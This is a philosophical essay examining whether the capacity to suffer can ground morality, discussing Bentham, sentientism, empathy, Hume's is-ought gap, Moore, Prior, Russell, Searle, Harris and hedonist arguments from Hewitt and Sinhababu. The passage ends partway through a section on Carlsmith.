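# Can the capacity to suffer ground morality?

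## What does it mean to base morality on the capacity to suffer?

Many philosophers hold that people owe moral concern to any being that can suffer, whatever its species or intelligence. The best-known statement of this idea is in a footnote to the seventeenth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering), asked there why the law had paid so little attention to the interests of animals.

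Bentham thought that laws grew out of mutual fear, and that animals were neglected because they had fewer means than people of turning fear to their advantage. He found no difference that would justify this neglect. He credited the French with having seen that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and he thought the number of an animal's legs or the hairiness of its skin was just as poor a reason. He also rejected reason and speech as dividing lines, because a grown horse or dog reasons and communicates better than a month-old baby. The question, he concluded, is "not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

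Bentham was arguing for laws against cruelty to animals, not for vegetarianism. In the same note he accepted killing animals for food, because he thought people are better off for it and the animals no worse off, since they do not dread death in advance and slaughter commonly hurts them less than a natural death would. In an 1825 *Letter to the editor of the Morning Chronicle*, he also accepted painful medical experiments on dogs, provided that the experiment had a definite purpose useful to mankind and a fair prospect of achieving it. He called it cruelty to inflict pain knowingly with no prospect of a greater good.

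Otto (2020), in *Bentham and the "Famous Footnote"*, concludes that animal liberationists have misread the note as a plea for treating the interests of all species as equivalent. Otto is plainly right about killing and eating animals. But Bentham also asked in the note why animals' interests had not received as much attention as human ones, with "allowance made for the difference in point of sensibility", which looks like a demand for equal attention to equal feeling. Someone could accept that demand and still eat beef only if they shared Bentham's beliefs about what a cow loses by dying.

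### Sentience, suffering and moral patients

"Sentience" here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. Some writers use the word more broadly, for the capacity for any conscious experience, and the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the two senses in *Sentience and Moral Status*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly takes Bentham to mean that a being counts morally if it can feel pain or pleasure, whether or not it has language or reason.

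Reacting to harm does not make a being sentient. Plants respond to damage, and their roots may grow towards water, but as far as anyone knows, plants feel nothing when they do this. *What is sentience?* uses this contrast to distinguish conscious beings from merely living ones. The essay also mentions that feeling can occur without its usual cause, as when amputees feel pain in a limb they no longer have.

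Suffering is experience that feels bad to the one who has it. Physical pain is the usual example, but fear, grief, nausea and the frustration of a caged animal also count.

A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. Philosophers also say that such a being has "moral status". *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal that there is some moral reason not to hurt for its own sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. Smashing a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour and not the car, whereas torturing a stray dog wrongs the dog.

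"Basing morality on the capacity to suffer" could mean that the capacity is enough to make a being a moral patient or, more ambitiously, that nothing without it is a moral patient. The view that all and only sentient individuals have moral status is usually called sentientism, and van der Deijl (2025) challenges two versions of it in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*. Chalmers disputes the claim that only sentient individuals have moral status. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, who are conscious and who perceive, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure or pain. He judges that killing one of them to save an hour's drive would be monstrous. An opponent can reply that a creature without feelings has no real desires, and so no interests that could be harmed.

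That dispute does not affect the modest claim. Chalmers himself readily accepts that a capacity for good or bad experience is sufficient for moral status. Someone who wants to stop cruelty to pigs needs only the modest claim, since the ambitious claim concerns beings that do not feel.

### Feeling with someone and being moved to help

A small girl wakes in a thunderstorm and screams. Her father is not afraid of thunder, but he holds her until it passes because her fear troubles him and he wants it to end. He feels compassion, which means being troubled by another's suffering and moved to relieve it, whether or not one shares the feeling. Her brother, in the next bed, hears her and starts to feel afraid himself. He knows that the fear began with her, and he pulls the pillow over his head. The brother feels empathy, which means coming to feel something like what another feels by perceiving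 or imagining their state.

The neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, adds the condition that a person who empathises knows the other person is the source of the feeling. The brother meets this condition. Without that knowledge he would have caught the fear, as people catch panic in a crowd. What happens under the pillow is what she calls empathic distress, in which the other's suffering becomes one's own burden and one usually wants to get away from it.

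The father's half of the example comes from the psychologist Paul Bloom, who thinks that kindness does not need empathy. In *Against Empathy*, Bloom makes the same point with doctors, saying that an anxious relative of his got most from those who stayed calm. *Empathy* (2017), a reply in the magazine Current Affairs, objects that Bloom finds no empathy in such cases only because he defines the word narrowly, as literally sharing the feeling. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. On the definition used here, a father empathises with his frightened daughter if he feels even a little of her fear, but not if he merely understands that she is afraid.

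In practice, feeling with someone and caring about them mostly occur together, and the first often leads to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* calls the link contingent, since a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough for concern, and people overwhelmed by another's misery may have no attention left for that person. *What is Sympathy?* explains that shared feeling alone can fail to make a person act because the emotion is about a danger the empathiser knows he is not in. Imagining a lion in pursuit, similarly, does not make anyone run.

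All of this is psychology. A father who felt neither fear nor concern might still have a reason to go to his daughter, and the argument from suffering is about whether he does. Some philosophers, most notably Arthur Schopenhauer, have thought that compassion is the foundation of morality, but that is a further claim that needs its own defence.

### Three claims about equality

People who say that all sentient beings are equal may have any of these in mind:

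- All sentient beings can suffer.
- All sentient beings can suffer equally.
- Equal suffering counts equally, whoever bears it.

Nearly all sentient beings can probably suffer, but this is not true by definition, because a being that had only pleasant experiences would still be sentient. Chalmers describes a real person who comes close to this, a Scottish woman named Jo Cameron who is insensitive to pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of positive experiences. Nobody concludes from this that other people may treat her however they like.

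The idea that all sentient beings can suffer equally is also a factual claim, but a far more doubtful one. It would mean that a shrimp, if shrimps feel anything, can suffer as much as a person with third-degree burns. Valadez argues in *Problems with Sentientist Politics* that sentience varies too much for a notion that ignores the differences to support equal moral standing for all sentient animals, or equal consideration of their interests.

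The last claim on the list is moral, and no measurement could confirm it. Suppose we could score suffering from 0 to 10, and that a mouse in a trap and a man with toothache both score 3 while a woman with a kidney stone scores 9. If equal suffering counts equally, we have equally strong reasons to relieve the mouse and the man, and a stronger reason to relieve the woman. This holds even if no mouse could ever reach 9. Valadez's point about variation may well be correct, but it is not enough by itself to defeat equal counting, because beings that differ in how much they can suffer may still sometimes suffer equally. The philosopher Peter Singer writes in *All Animals Are Equal* that "Equality is a moral idea, not an assertion of fact", and applies this first to human beings. For Singer, the case against racism does not depend on geneticists finding that all groups have the same abilities.

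Counting interests equally does not mean treating all beings the same. Singer thinks that death is not very bad for most animals but very bad for an ordinary adult human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this difference alone would give us a much stronger reason to save a person than a rabbit, even if the two had the same moral status.

A person can accept that animals suffer, and that their suffering matters, without giving their interests the same weight as comparable human interests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes theories on which an animal's sentience is sufficient reason not to harm it directly, but when human and animal interests conflict, human interests receive more consideration because human beings are rational, autonomous and self-conscious. The account in *Moral Status* instead gives the comparable interests of all sentient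 beings the same weight.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that leads from the fact of suffering to a morality for everybody has four steps. Each invites an objection.

1. Suffering is bad for the one who suffers. A sceptic will say that this reports only that the sufferer dislikes the feeling and wants it to stop.
2. So it gives others a reason to act. What is bad for her may give her a reason to end it without giving one to anybody else.
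3. That reason has the same strength whoever suffers. Nearly every parent would relieve their own child's pain before the equal pain of a stranger's child, and few people think that the parent is making a mistake.
4. So there are definite rules that everyone must follow. Reasons conflict, and a collection of reasons, however strong, is not yet a rule for what to do when they do.

The suffering principle, as used here, is the claim that suffering gives everyone a moral reason to prevent it and that equal suffering counts equally, whoever bears it. It corresponds to steps 2 and 3.

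Steps 2 and 4 begin with "so" because each is supposed to follow from what comes before. David Hume's complaint about writers who slide from "is" to "ought" applies to step 2, at least if step 1 merely describes how sufferers feel. Step 3 has no "so" because it is an extra premise. Someone can sincerely hold that a stranger's agony gives him a reason to help and that his brother's agony gives him a stronger one, without any apparent contradiction. Singer appeals to consistency to try to show that this position is still unstable.

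### Why a strict ethical code may not follow

A strict ethical code is a set of rules that classes every choice as required, allowed or forbidden, and that binds people whatever they care about. Completeness and authority over people who would rather ignore the code are both demanding requirements.

Even if steps 1 to 3 are true, having a reason to do something does not mean being required to do it. Someone who could spare a stranger years of dialysis by donating a kidney has a strong reason to do so, yet most people think he does nothing wrong by keeping both. They may be mistaken, but to show that, one needs a premise about how much people must sacrifice for one another, and steps 1 to 3 do not include one.

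*What is sentience?* concludes that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for moral standing, but warns that no duty to prevent pain follows from that, because duties depend on weighing all the relevant moral considerations. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) makes the same point using the example of eating meat. Even someone certain that sentience settles who deserves moral consideration could not tell whether eating meat is wrong without also knowing whether animals have rights, or how to weigh their interests against everyone else's.

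People who agree that a dog's pain matters exactly as much as a person's can still disagree about how the dog may be treated. Suppose a painful experiment on one dog will very probably lead to a treatment that spares a thousand patients the same pain. A utilitarian adds up the suffering on each side and approves. A defender of animal rights forbids the experiment because the dog is not a tool for other people's benefit. They disagree about what moral status involves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both views. For utilitarians, moral status means that a being's interests are included in the calculation of the best overall result. For their opponents, it means that there are reasons to treat the being in certain ways, which come before that calculation and may conflict with it. The first three steps don't favour either view.

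The suffering principle sometimes leaves a choice open simply because the reasons on each side balance. If two patients are in equal pain and a nurse has only one dose of morphine, she has equally strong reasons to give it to each. A complete moral code would have to settle whether she may choose as she likes, must toss a coin, or should split the dose so that each gets a little relief, and the equal strength of her reasons cannot settle this.

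A separate problem is whether suffering gives everyone a reason to act. On a strong reading of "gives others a reason", even a torturer without pity has a reason to stop. On a weak reading, suffering gives reasons only to people who already care about it. The suffering principle needs the strong reading because it applies to everyone. But someone who accepts that reading may still doubt that the rules about kidneys, experiments and morphine have the same authority, because they rest on additional premises about sacrifice and weighing. Those premises might be matters of convention or choice, even though the badness of agony is not. Two societies could both take the pain of dogs fully seriously, yet one could ban the experiment and the other license it, and no fact about suffering would show which was wrong.

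## Can an "ought" follow from the fact that beings suffer?

Step 2 of the argument moves from a statement about how things are for a sufferer to a statement about what other people have reason to do. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic complaint about such moves in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that every moral system he had met begins with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then passes without notice to statements joined by "ought" and "ought not". Hume thought that because "ought" expresses something new, a writer should explain how it could be deduced from statements of such a different kind. Such a deduction seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

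Suppose a man out walking comes across a calf tangled in barbed wire, and a friend tells him, "This animal is in agony, so you ought to help it." The friend has offered one premise and a conclusion, and nothing in logic connects them. He needs to add something like this:

- If an animal is in agony and you can help it, you ought to help it.

With that added, the argument is valid. But the addition is a bridge premise, one that links a description to an "ought", and it is itself a moral claim that the walker might dispute. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, finds the same gap in arguments that base duty on God's commands. "I ought to do X" does not follow from "God commands that I do X" without the premise that I ought to do what God commands. More description won't close the gap. A vet could report the calf's heart rate, the damage to its leg and how many hours it has left,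 and the friend would still need a bridge premise.

Earlier in the same section, Hume makes a bolder claim. He says that someone who examines a wilful murder from every side will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until they look within themselves and find a feeling of disapproval. On that view, the wrongness of leaving the calf would lie in the onlooker's feelings. The point about deduction doesn't depend on this claim. Pigden regards the is-ought passage as largely independent of Hume's case for a moral sense, and he is surely right that people who disagree with Hume about feelings can accept it. Someone can believe that cruelty is wrong whatever anybody feels about it, and also that its wrongness doesn't follow logically from a description of the cruel act.

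### Moore's open question

The quickest way to get a bridge premise would be to make it true by definition. If "bad" simply meant "involving suffering", then anyone who understood the words and admitted that the calf was suffering would also have to admit that its state was bad.

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that definitions of this kind fail. He was discussing definitions of "good", but his test works just as well on "bad". If "bad" meant "involving suffering", the question "This is suffering, but is it bad?" would be as pointless as "Fritz is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" Yet people ask it and understand it, as when a runner asks it about the last miles of a marathon or a judge asks it about a murderer's remorse. So "bad" does not mean "involving suffering". Moore also concluded that goodness must be a simple property, distinct from any that the natural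 sciences study.

The usual reply is that the test shows a difference in meaning, but not that the words name different properties. Someone who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though it is. People had to discover this, because it doesn't follow from the meanings of the words. In the same way, badness, or one kind of badness, might just be suffering, even though anyone who knows English can sensibly ask whether it is. Pigden argues on these lines that Moore needed a "naive and dubious Platonism" to get from the indefinability of the word "good" to a separate property of goodness.

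The reply is good, but it only shows that the identity is possible. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, since its composition explains why it boils and freezes as it does and why an electric current splits it into two gases. It is hard to say what observation would support "badness is suffering" in the same way. Besides, Pigden counts an identity between a moral property and a natural one as a moral premise, so the walker's friend would still have to add it to his argument and defend it.

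### Prior's tea-drinkers

Some philosophers have doubted that logic prevents us from deriving an "ought" from an "is". The New Zealand logician A. N. Prior defended Hume's rule against such derivations in a 1949 book but argued against it in a 1960 article. His most famous example, as Pigden simplifies it, starts from the premise "Tea-drinking is common in England" and concludes that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. The inference is valid because a true statement remains true when one adds "or" and any other statement. Brown (2015) sets out the resulting dilemma in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*. Either the conclusion, which is only partly about what ought to be done, is a moral statement or it is not.

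- If it is moral, then a moral conclusion has followed from a premise about tea.
- If it is not moral, take it as a premise and add another non-moral one, "Tea-drinking is not common in England." From these two it follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, and that is certainly a moral conclusion.

This feels like a trick. "The calf is in agony, so either the calf is in agony or you ought to help it" is valid, but the calf's agony makes the conclusion true whatever the walker's duties are. To derive "you ought to help it" from that conclusion, he would need the premise that the calf is not in agony, which he knows is false.

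Pigden observes that Prior's inference remains valid if its moral predicate is replaced with "are hedgehogs". If tea-drinking is common in England, then either it is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. He proves that, in standard logic, if a predicate appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other predicate leaves the argument valid. So if facts about agony entailed a conclusion containing "ought to help the calf", they would also entail the same conclusion with "ought to kick the calf" in its place.

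The result makes Hume's rule rather less significant, because the rule is a special case of the principle that an argument's conclusion can't contain what its premises don't. Conclusions about hedgehogs can't be derived from premises that don't mention hedgehogs either, and nobody infers from this that hedgehogs are a matter of taste. But we can support a premise about hedgehogs by observing them, whereas it is far from clear where to look for support for a premise about "ought".

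### Russell's version of the barrier

Pigden's proof treats "ought" as a word with no logic of its own. The philosopher Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), gives it one, and so has to deal with some further difficult cases. She classifies sentences by what could make them false, not by whether they contain the word "ought." A sentence is normative, in her sense, if a change in the norms alone could make it go from true to false.

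To make that exact, she imagines all the ways things might go and marks some of them as acceptable. "You ought to do X" is true when you do X in every acceptable one. Suppose there are only two possibilities. In the first, which is the actual one, the calf is in agony and the walker goes on his way. In the second, he cuts the wire. If only the second is acceptable, "he ought to help" is true, but if only the first is acceptable, it is false, even though the calf is in just as much agony. The argument is therefore invalid, because its premise can be true while its conclusion is false.

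Russell calls such a change of marking a shift, and the whole arrangement (the possibilities, which of them is actual and which are acceptable) a model. Her theorem is that a normative conclusion φ does not follow from a non-normative set of premises Γ unless φ is true in every shift of every model in which Γ is true.

The "unless" clause lets Russell answer Prior. Russell counts the sentence about tea and New Zealanders as normative because, if few people in England drank tea, its truth would depend on the norms. But given that tea-drinking is common, no change of norms can make the sentence false, so the first half of the dilemma falls under the exception. In the second half the same sentence is a premise, so the premises are already normative. Brown instead denies that the mixed sentence is moral, and holds that premises can be moral together though none of them is moral alone. Similarly,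 neither "You are either a genius or an idiot" nor "You are no genius" is an insult by itself, but saying both is insulting.

The clause also covers the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the walker cannot possibly reach the calf, it follows that he has no obligation to reach it, which looks like a moral conclusion from a plain fact. Vranas (2010) used a related case, that whatever is necessary is obligatory, to object to an earlier version of the barrier by Greg Restall and Russell. Neither case helps the friend, because the exception arises where the norms cannot vary given the facts, and the walker can either free the calf or walk on. As long as both are possible, there is a marking on which he does nothing wrong by leaving.

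Hume's rule may seem less alarming beside the parallel barriers that Russell proves with the same method. With similar exceptions, premises about particular cases do not entail a universal law, and premises about the past do not entail anything about the future. Philosophy Now's review of her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) explains such a barrier as a bar on deriving a conclusion of one logical type from premises of another. The barrier rules out only deduction, and many reasonable beliefs do not rest on deduction. For example, people still believe the sun will rise tomorrow even though they cannot deduce it from past sunrises.

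The theorem also concerns only logic. In a later paper, *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden separates what follows by logical form from what follows by the meanings of words. "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" is not valid by form, because it has the same form as "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers". But the meaning of "bachelor" still makes it impossible for a bachelor to have a wife. Someone who thinks that agony necessarily gives people a reason to stop it can similarly say that Russell's markings on which leaving the calf is perfectly acceptable describe something impossible. Logic can neither confirm nor refute this.

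### Searle on promises

The American philosopher John Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), tried to build a link of just this sort out of the meaning of promising. His derivation has five lines:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones made Smith a promise.
3. In promising, Jones took on an obligation to hand over the money.
4. Jones therefore has that obligation.
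5. Therefore he ought to pay.

Searle adds premises between the steps of his argument: that Jones was speaking seriously (not acting in a play, for example), that to promise is by definition to undertake an obligation, and that other things are equal. He thinks none of them is a moral premise.

The first objection was to the proviso about other things being equal, since one must apparently know something moral to know that nothing cancels or outweighs Jones's obligation. Searle replied by moving the proviso into the conclusion, which then reads "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay", and Pigden agrees that this is still a substantial moral claim. Pigden thinks a different objection succeeds, one that goes back to R. M. Hare. If Carlsen has put Anand in check, Anand ought to get out of check, but only according to the rules of chess. Similarly, Jones's words imply only that he ought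 to pay according to the rules of promising, which does not settle whether anyone ought to follow those rules. Searle had already set that question apart because it is asked about the institution from outside. He held that within the institution, "ought one to keep one's promises?" is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides.

Even if Searle is right that an "ought" can follow from the fact that someone made a promise, his argument does not show that the walker ought to help the calf. The walker has promised it nothing, and being in pain, unlike promising, is not an act within an institution he has joined. On Searle's reasoning, a vet who had sworn to relieve animal suffering would have an obligation to help, but it would come from the oath. The suffering principle requires the calf's agony to give even passers-by who have sworn nothing a reason to help.

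### The worst possible misery for everyone

Sam Harris, an American writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, argued in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that moral questions have right answers within the reach of science. His *Facts & Values* (2024) restates the argument. Values, he says, depend on conscious minds and their capacity for well-being and suffering. Because minds are natural phenomena subject to natural laws, he concludes that there are facts about which ways of living lead to misery and which lead away from it. To show that well-being is not an arbitrary standard, he asks the reader to consider the worst possible misery for everyone. He says that if the word "bad" means anything, it applies there, and that nobody can coherently doubt this.

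In 2013 Harris offered a prize for the best refutation of his argument. The philosopher Russell Blackford judged the essays and chose Ryan Born's, which Harris published in *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014). Born objects that Harris presupposes the two claims that matter most, that well-being is what is good and that people ought to maximise it. Scientists can find out what promotes well-being, but no experiment supports either claim.

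Harris had already replied to this kind of objection by comparing the study of morality to science in general, which presupposes values such as logical consistency and respect for evidence, and to medicine, which presupposes that health is good. Born thinks neither comparison works. A commitment to consistency and evidence does not determine which theory in physics will win, whereas Harris's starting points settle in advance which theory of morality is correct. And medicine is inconceivable without the aim of health, but a study of morality need not take well-being as the highest good, since serious rival theories exist.

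In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape* (2014), Harris answers Born in two ways that are in tension. He first says that Born demands a self-justification that no science can provide, since physics cannot justify the tools needed to do physics. He then proposes to do without a separate "ought". On his account, "You shouldn't lie" is just another way of saying that lying needlessly complicates people's lives, destroys reputations and undermines trust. He thinks there need be no imperative to be good, just as there is none to be sane.

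The second move fails Moore's test. A con man may agree that lying undermines trust and still wonder whether he should lie to this customer, so the two sentences are not synonyms. The word "needlessly" also brings in a value judgment, because somebody has to decide which complications were worth it. If Harris is willing to drop the "ought", he has not derived it.

Even a perfectly selfish man would agree that universal misery is bad and want to escape it, because he would be in agony too. We can't infer anything from his agreement about a situation in which only a calf is suffering. Blackford reports a related objection from several entrants, that agreeing about universal misery doesn't commit anyone to maximising the total well-being of all conscious creatures.

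### Taking the badness of suffering as an axiom

Harris's first move still has some merit. Justification ends somewhere in every subject, and it would be unreasonable to expect ethics alone to prove its starting points. *Effective altruism and ethical science*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this double standard. So one might accept as an axiom the bridge premise that if something causes suffering, there is reason to prevent it.

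Born's objection is weaker against the bridge premise than against Harris. Harris has to assume that only well-being has value, which rules out rival theories from the outset. The bridge premise implies only that suffering counts for something. A virtue ethicist can easily accept that, and virtue ethics is Born's example of a rival to utilitarianism. Not everyone accepts the premise, since Kant denied that people owe animals anything directly, but it is far less partisan than the claim that everyone ought to maximise well-being.

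However, a moral theory that starts from one axiom tends to need others. In *On the Negative Definiteness of Morality* (2019), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad starts from "It is wrong to hurt", which he thinks we feel and cannot derive from logic or evidence, and infers that it is right to minimise hurt. He then notes that minimising hurt purely by numbers could favour killing all sentient beings except insects, which are the most numerous. To avoid this, he restricts the principle to needless hurt, adds that killing a sentient being needlessly is much the same as hurting it, and gives some priority to the vital interests of humans. These additions may be sensible, but they are further moral premises that do not follow from "It is wrong to hurt".

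The comparison with other sciences fails most clearly when someone rejects the axiom. Suppose that the walker looks at the calf, understands that it is in agony, and does not care. Harris says that people who don't value human flourishing can be excluded from discussions of morality, just as a creationist who wants physics to match the Book of Genesis can be excluded from a physics conference. But the creationist will make predictions that fail, and someone who rejects logic or evidence will soon be unable to get anything done. The walker has made no false prediction and has not contradicted himself. He is more like a geometer who drops Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and gets a different, consistent geometry. A defender of the axiom can tell him that he is morally mistaken, and may be correct, but can't point to any other error in his thinking.

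### Making the "ought" depend on caring

One might instead tie the "ought" to something the walker already wants. "If you want the calf's pain to stop, you ought to cut the wire" needs little more than the fact that cutting the wire will stop the pain. On one reading, it merely reports that fact, so it involves no step from "is" to "ought". On another, it relies on the principle that people ought to take the means to their ends, which is itself an "ought", though one that few people contest. Hume would have been comfortable with this approach. He wrote that nothing concerns us more than our own sentiments, and that if these favour virtue, no more is needed to regulate our conduct.

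This approach is enough for most audiences, because most people do care when they see an animal in agony. Its weakness is that what a person ought to do depends on what he cares about. A man who cares about calves but not rats ought to help only the calves, and if he is too tired to care about either, he has no reason to help at all. The suffering principle would therefore be true only if people happened to care about suffering.

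To the walker who does not care, a defender of this approach can offer only other reasons, such as the farmer's gratitude or the law against cruelty. Harris tries to do better by saying that some people "don't know what they're missing". He imagines that we could one day painlessly alter the preferences of psychopaths, who would then see that they had cared about the wrong things. But if we altered kind people in the opposite direction, they would presumably be glad to be rid of their pity. Someone's approval of a change after undergoing it is therefore poor evidence that the change was for the better. Harris may be right that a more compassionate life would be richer for the walker, and if so, the walker has a reason to cultivate compassion. But that reason would come from his own flourishing rather than from the suffering of the calf he frees.

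Harnad calls complete indifference to the hurt of others psychopathic. That is a fair description of the walker, but he could accept it without seeing it as a reason to turn back.

### Denying that suffering is a bare fact

The remaining option is to deny that "this animal is in agony" is a purely descriptive premise. Suffering feels bad by definition, and perhaps one cannot fully describe it without including some value. If suffering is itself bad, then the friend's first premise was already evaluative, and he was not trying to derive an "ought" from a mere "is".

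Some of Searle's critics made a similar proposal about promises, saying that "promise" must be an evaluative word. He answered that the facts about what Jones said and when he said it are enough to make it true that he promised, so if the word is evaluative, a value has followed from facts anyway. Likewise, if how the calf's pain feels is enough to make it suffering, and suffering is bad, then a fact about experience is enough to make something bad. So this option doesn't really avoid the gap between fact and value. It amounts to the claim that the two are connected in one case, by the nature of what is felt and not by the rules of logic. Neither Russell's theorem nor Moore's open question rules out such a connection.

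On this view, the indifferent walker not only lacks sympathy but is also wrong about the calf or has not grasped what agony is. But he may deny that he has missed anything. He can accept that the calf's state is as bad for the calf as his own worst pain was for him, and still ask why that gives him a reason to act.

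## Is suffering bad in itself?

If a woman takes a pill for a migraine and her husband asks why, "My head hurts" is a complete answer. It would be strange for him to then ask what is bad about her head hurting.

The walker who left the calf in the wire would have understood her, because he accepted that agony is bad for whoever is in it. That claim is step 1 of the argument. Almost everybody believes it, but philosophers disagree sharply about what makes it true.

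Suffering feels bad by definition, but calling the migraine bad for the woman also means that it gives her a reason to end it, and to avoid the next one if she can. Calling it bad in itself adds that this reason does not come from the migraine's effects, such as a lost day's work. Something bad in itself can still be worth having for its effects, like the pain that makes a child snatch her hand from a stove.

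The disagreement is about whether the woman wants the migraine to stop because it is bad, or whether it is bad because she wants it to stop. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, tend to say that she wants it to stop because it is bad. Antirealists deny that there are such truths, and those who still speak of good and bad tend to say that the migraine is bad because she wants it to stop.

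### Badness as a feeling

The most direct way to defend the realist's order is to say that we feel badness itself. Hewitt (2008) argues for this in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*. (She later published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, and other philosophers usually discuss her theory under that name.) Qualia are felt qualities, such as the look of yellow or the smell of cinnamon. Hewitt thinks that pain, fear, depression, despair and the taste of a food one dislikes all share one such quality, and that the only accurate word for it is "badness".

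Hewitt also claims that people get their concept of badness from this feeling. If so, it is contradictory to say that an experience has the quality but is not at all bad in itself. Moore's open question seems to show otherwise. Hewitt replies that the question only feels open because people are also thinking about the experience's effects, or about other good and bad things they associate with it.

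Hewitt calls suffering objectively bad, meaning that its badness does not depend on anyone's judgement about it, just as a man's toothache hurts even if he believes toothaches are an illusion. This may sound odd because suffering is a feeling, but Sinhababu (2024), in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, points out that "subjective" experience is experience inside the mind, and that facts about it need not depend on anyone's attitude towards it.

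Some of Hewitt's evidence comes from patients who say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Morphine and other opiates can have this effect, and so can a prefrontal lobotomy or damage to the anterior cingulate cortex. She concludes that ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation (which differs between a stab and a burn) and a feeling of badness, and that the drugs remove only the feeling of badness.

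The patients' reports do not settle what the drug removes. The philosopher Austen Clark thinks that it is a motive. On his account, a sensation is painful because the person who has it is disposed to avoid it, and the same sensation in someone with different preferences might be less painful. Hewitt replies with cases in which avoidance and feeling come apart:

- People with a severed spinal cord may pull a leg away from something harmful without reporting any pain.
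- A patient whose brain the researcher C. W. Sem-Jacobsen stimulated through electrodes smiled and laughed as if she enjoyed it, until one day she angrily said that she was fed up and did not enjoy it at all.
- Newborn babies cannot plan an escape from anything, and yet they seem to feel pain.

These cases are good evidence that suffering is more than a tendency to get away from something, but weaker evidence that this further element is badness. The woman with the electrodes said that she did not enjoy the stimulation, and an antirealist can accept her report. Hewitt needs to show that the feeling is bad in itself, but the reports fit equally well with a feeling that is bad because people dislike it.

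### Sinhababu's two arguments

Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, tries to show that we can know such a thing. Hedonism, in his sense, is the view that pleasure is the only good thing and displeasure the only bad one. He states his arguments in terms of pleasure but says that they support the badness of displeasure equally. In terms of displeasure, the premises of his Reliability Argument are these:

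- How reliable a process is depends on how likely the beliefs it produces are to be true.
- Introspection, which means attending to what one's own experience is like, reliably produces the belief that displeasure is bad.
- No other process reliably produces moral beliefs without relying on moral beliefs that people already have.

He concludes that displeasure is probably the only bad thing.

The opening premise is close to a definition. If 95.4 per cent of the beliefs that a process produces are true, and we know nothing else about one of them, we should think it 95.4 per cent likely to be true. Sinhababu defends introspection by starting with beliefs that have nothing to do with morality. People who attend to a sound as they hear it can tell that it has a volume, and it would be bizarre to doubt them. He compares the step from volume to badness with Galileo's use of the telescope. Galileo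 knew that it worked for distant things on earth, so he was entitled to trust it when he saw moons around Jupiter.

Sinhababu defends the last premise by appealing to disagreement and evolution. So many societies have thought genocide was right that whatever process produces most people's moral beliefs must often go wrong. Natural selection also favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and have children, whether or not those beliefs were true.

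Someone who only wants to show that suffering is bad doesn't need the last premise, which is there to rule out other values. The argument then depends on whether introspection alone can tell us that displeasure is bad, and not just what it feels like. Suppose a man attends to his toothache and reports that it throbs, feels awful, and gives him a reason to see a dentist. He is surely right on all three counts, but it is not obvious that he found the reason in the ache as he found the throbbing. Galileo used his telescope on more of the same kind of thing, namely objects that give off or reflect light, but it is disputed whether a reason is the kind of thing one can find by attending to an ache.

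Sinhababu's Universality Argument does not depend on introspection. Put in terms of displeasure again, it runs:

- Something is bad if and only if it should displease every possible being with moral feelings.
- Something should displease a being if and only if it makes that being's displeasure accurate.
- Only displeasure makes displeasure accurate for every such being.

It follows that badness is displeasure. The first premise covers all possible beings, including Tolkien's hobbits, because Sinhababu thinks morality must be the same for everyone. He supports this premise by showing how well it fits other moral words. For example, to call an action wrong is to say that anyone who did it should feel guilty.

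The link between "should" and accuracy comes from treating feelings as representations of the world, like visual experiences. Someone who looks at a triangle should see a triangle, and this "should" means only that seeing one would be accurate. The remaining premise rests on the idea that accuracy is sameness. A quotation is accurate if it has the same words as the original, and "vroom vroom" is accurate to the extent that it sounds like a car. Likewise, horror at another person's suffering is accurate because both are unpleasant.

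However, many accurate representations do not resemble what they represent, such as the reading on a petrol gauge. Fear is a problem for Sinhababu, because fear of a snake seems accurate if the snake is dangerous, whether or not the snake is afraid. He rejects other accounts of accuracy because they would give different beings different moral truths, so he would presumably reply that what is dangerous also differs from one being to another. But that reply will persuade only people who already believe that the same moral truths hold for all possible beings, and antirealists do not. The argument's conclusion also goes well beyond step 1, because it is about how everyone should feel about anyone's suffering.

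### What acquaintance with pain can teach

Some philosophers say that we are "directly acquainted" with our own experiences, with nothing in between that could mislead us. In an essay against what he calls meta-ethical hedonism, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is suspicious of this idea but grants it for the sake of argument. He also grants that people's convictions about the badness of pain are unusually strong. But he denies that acquaintance gives those convictions a better foundation than other moral convictions have, and argues this separately for two kinds of realist.

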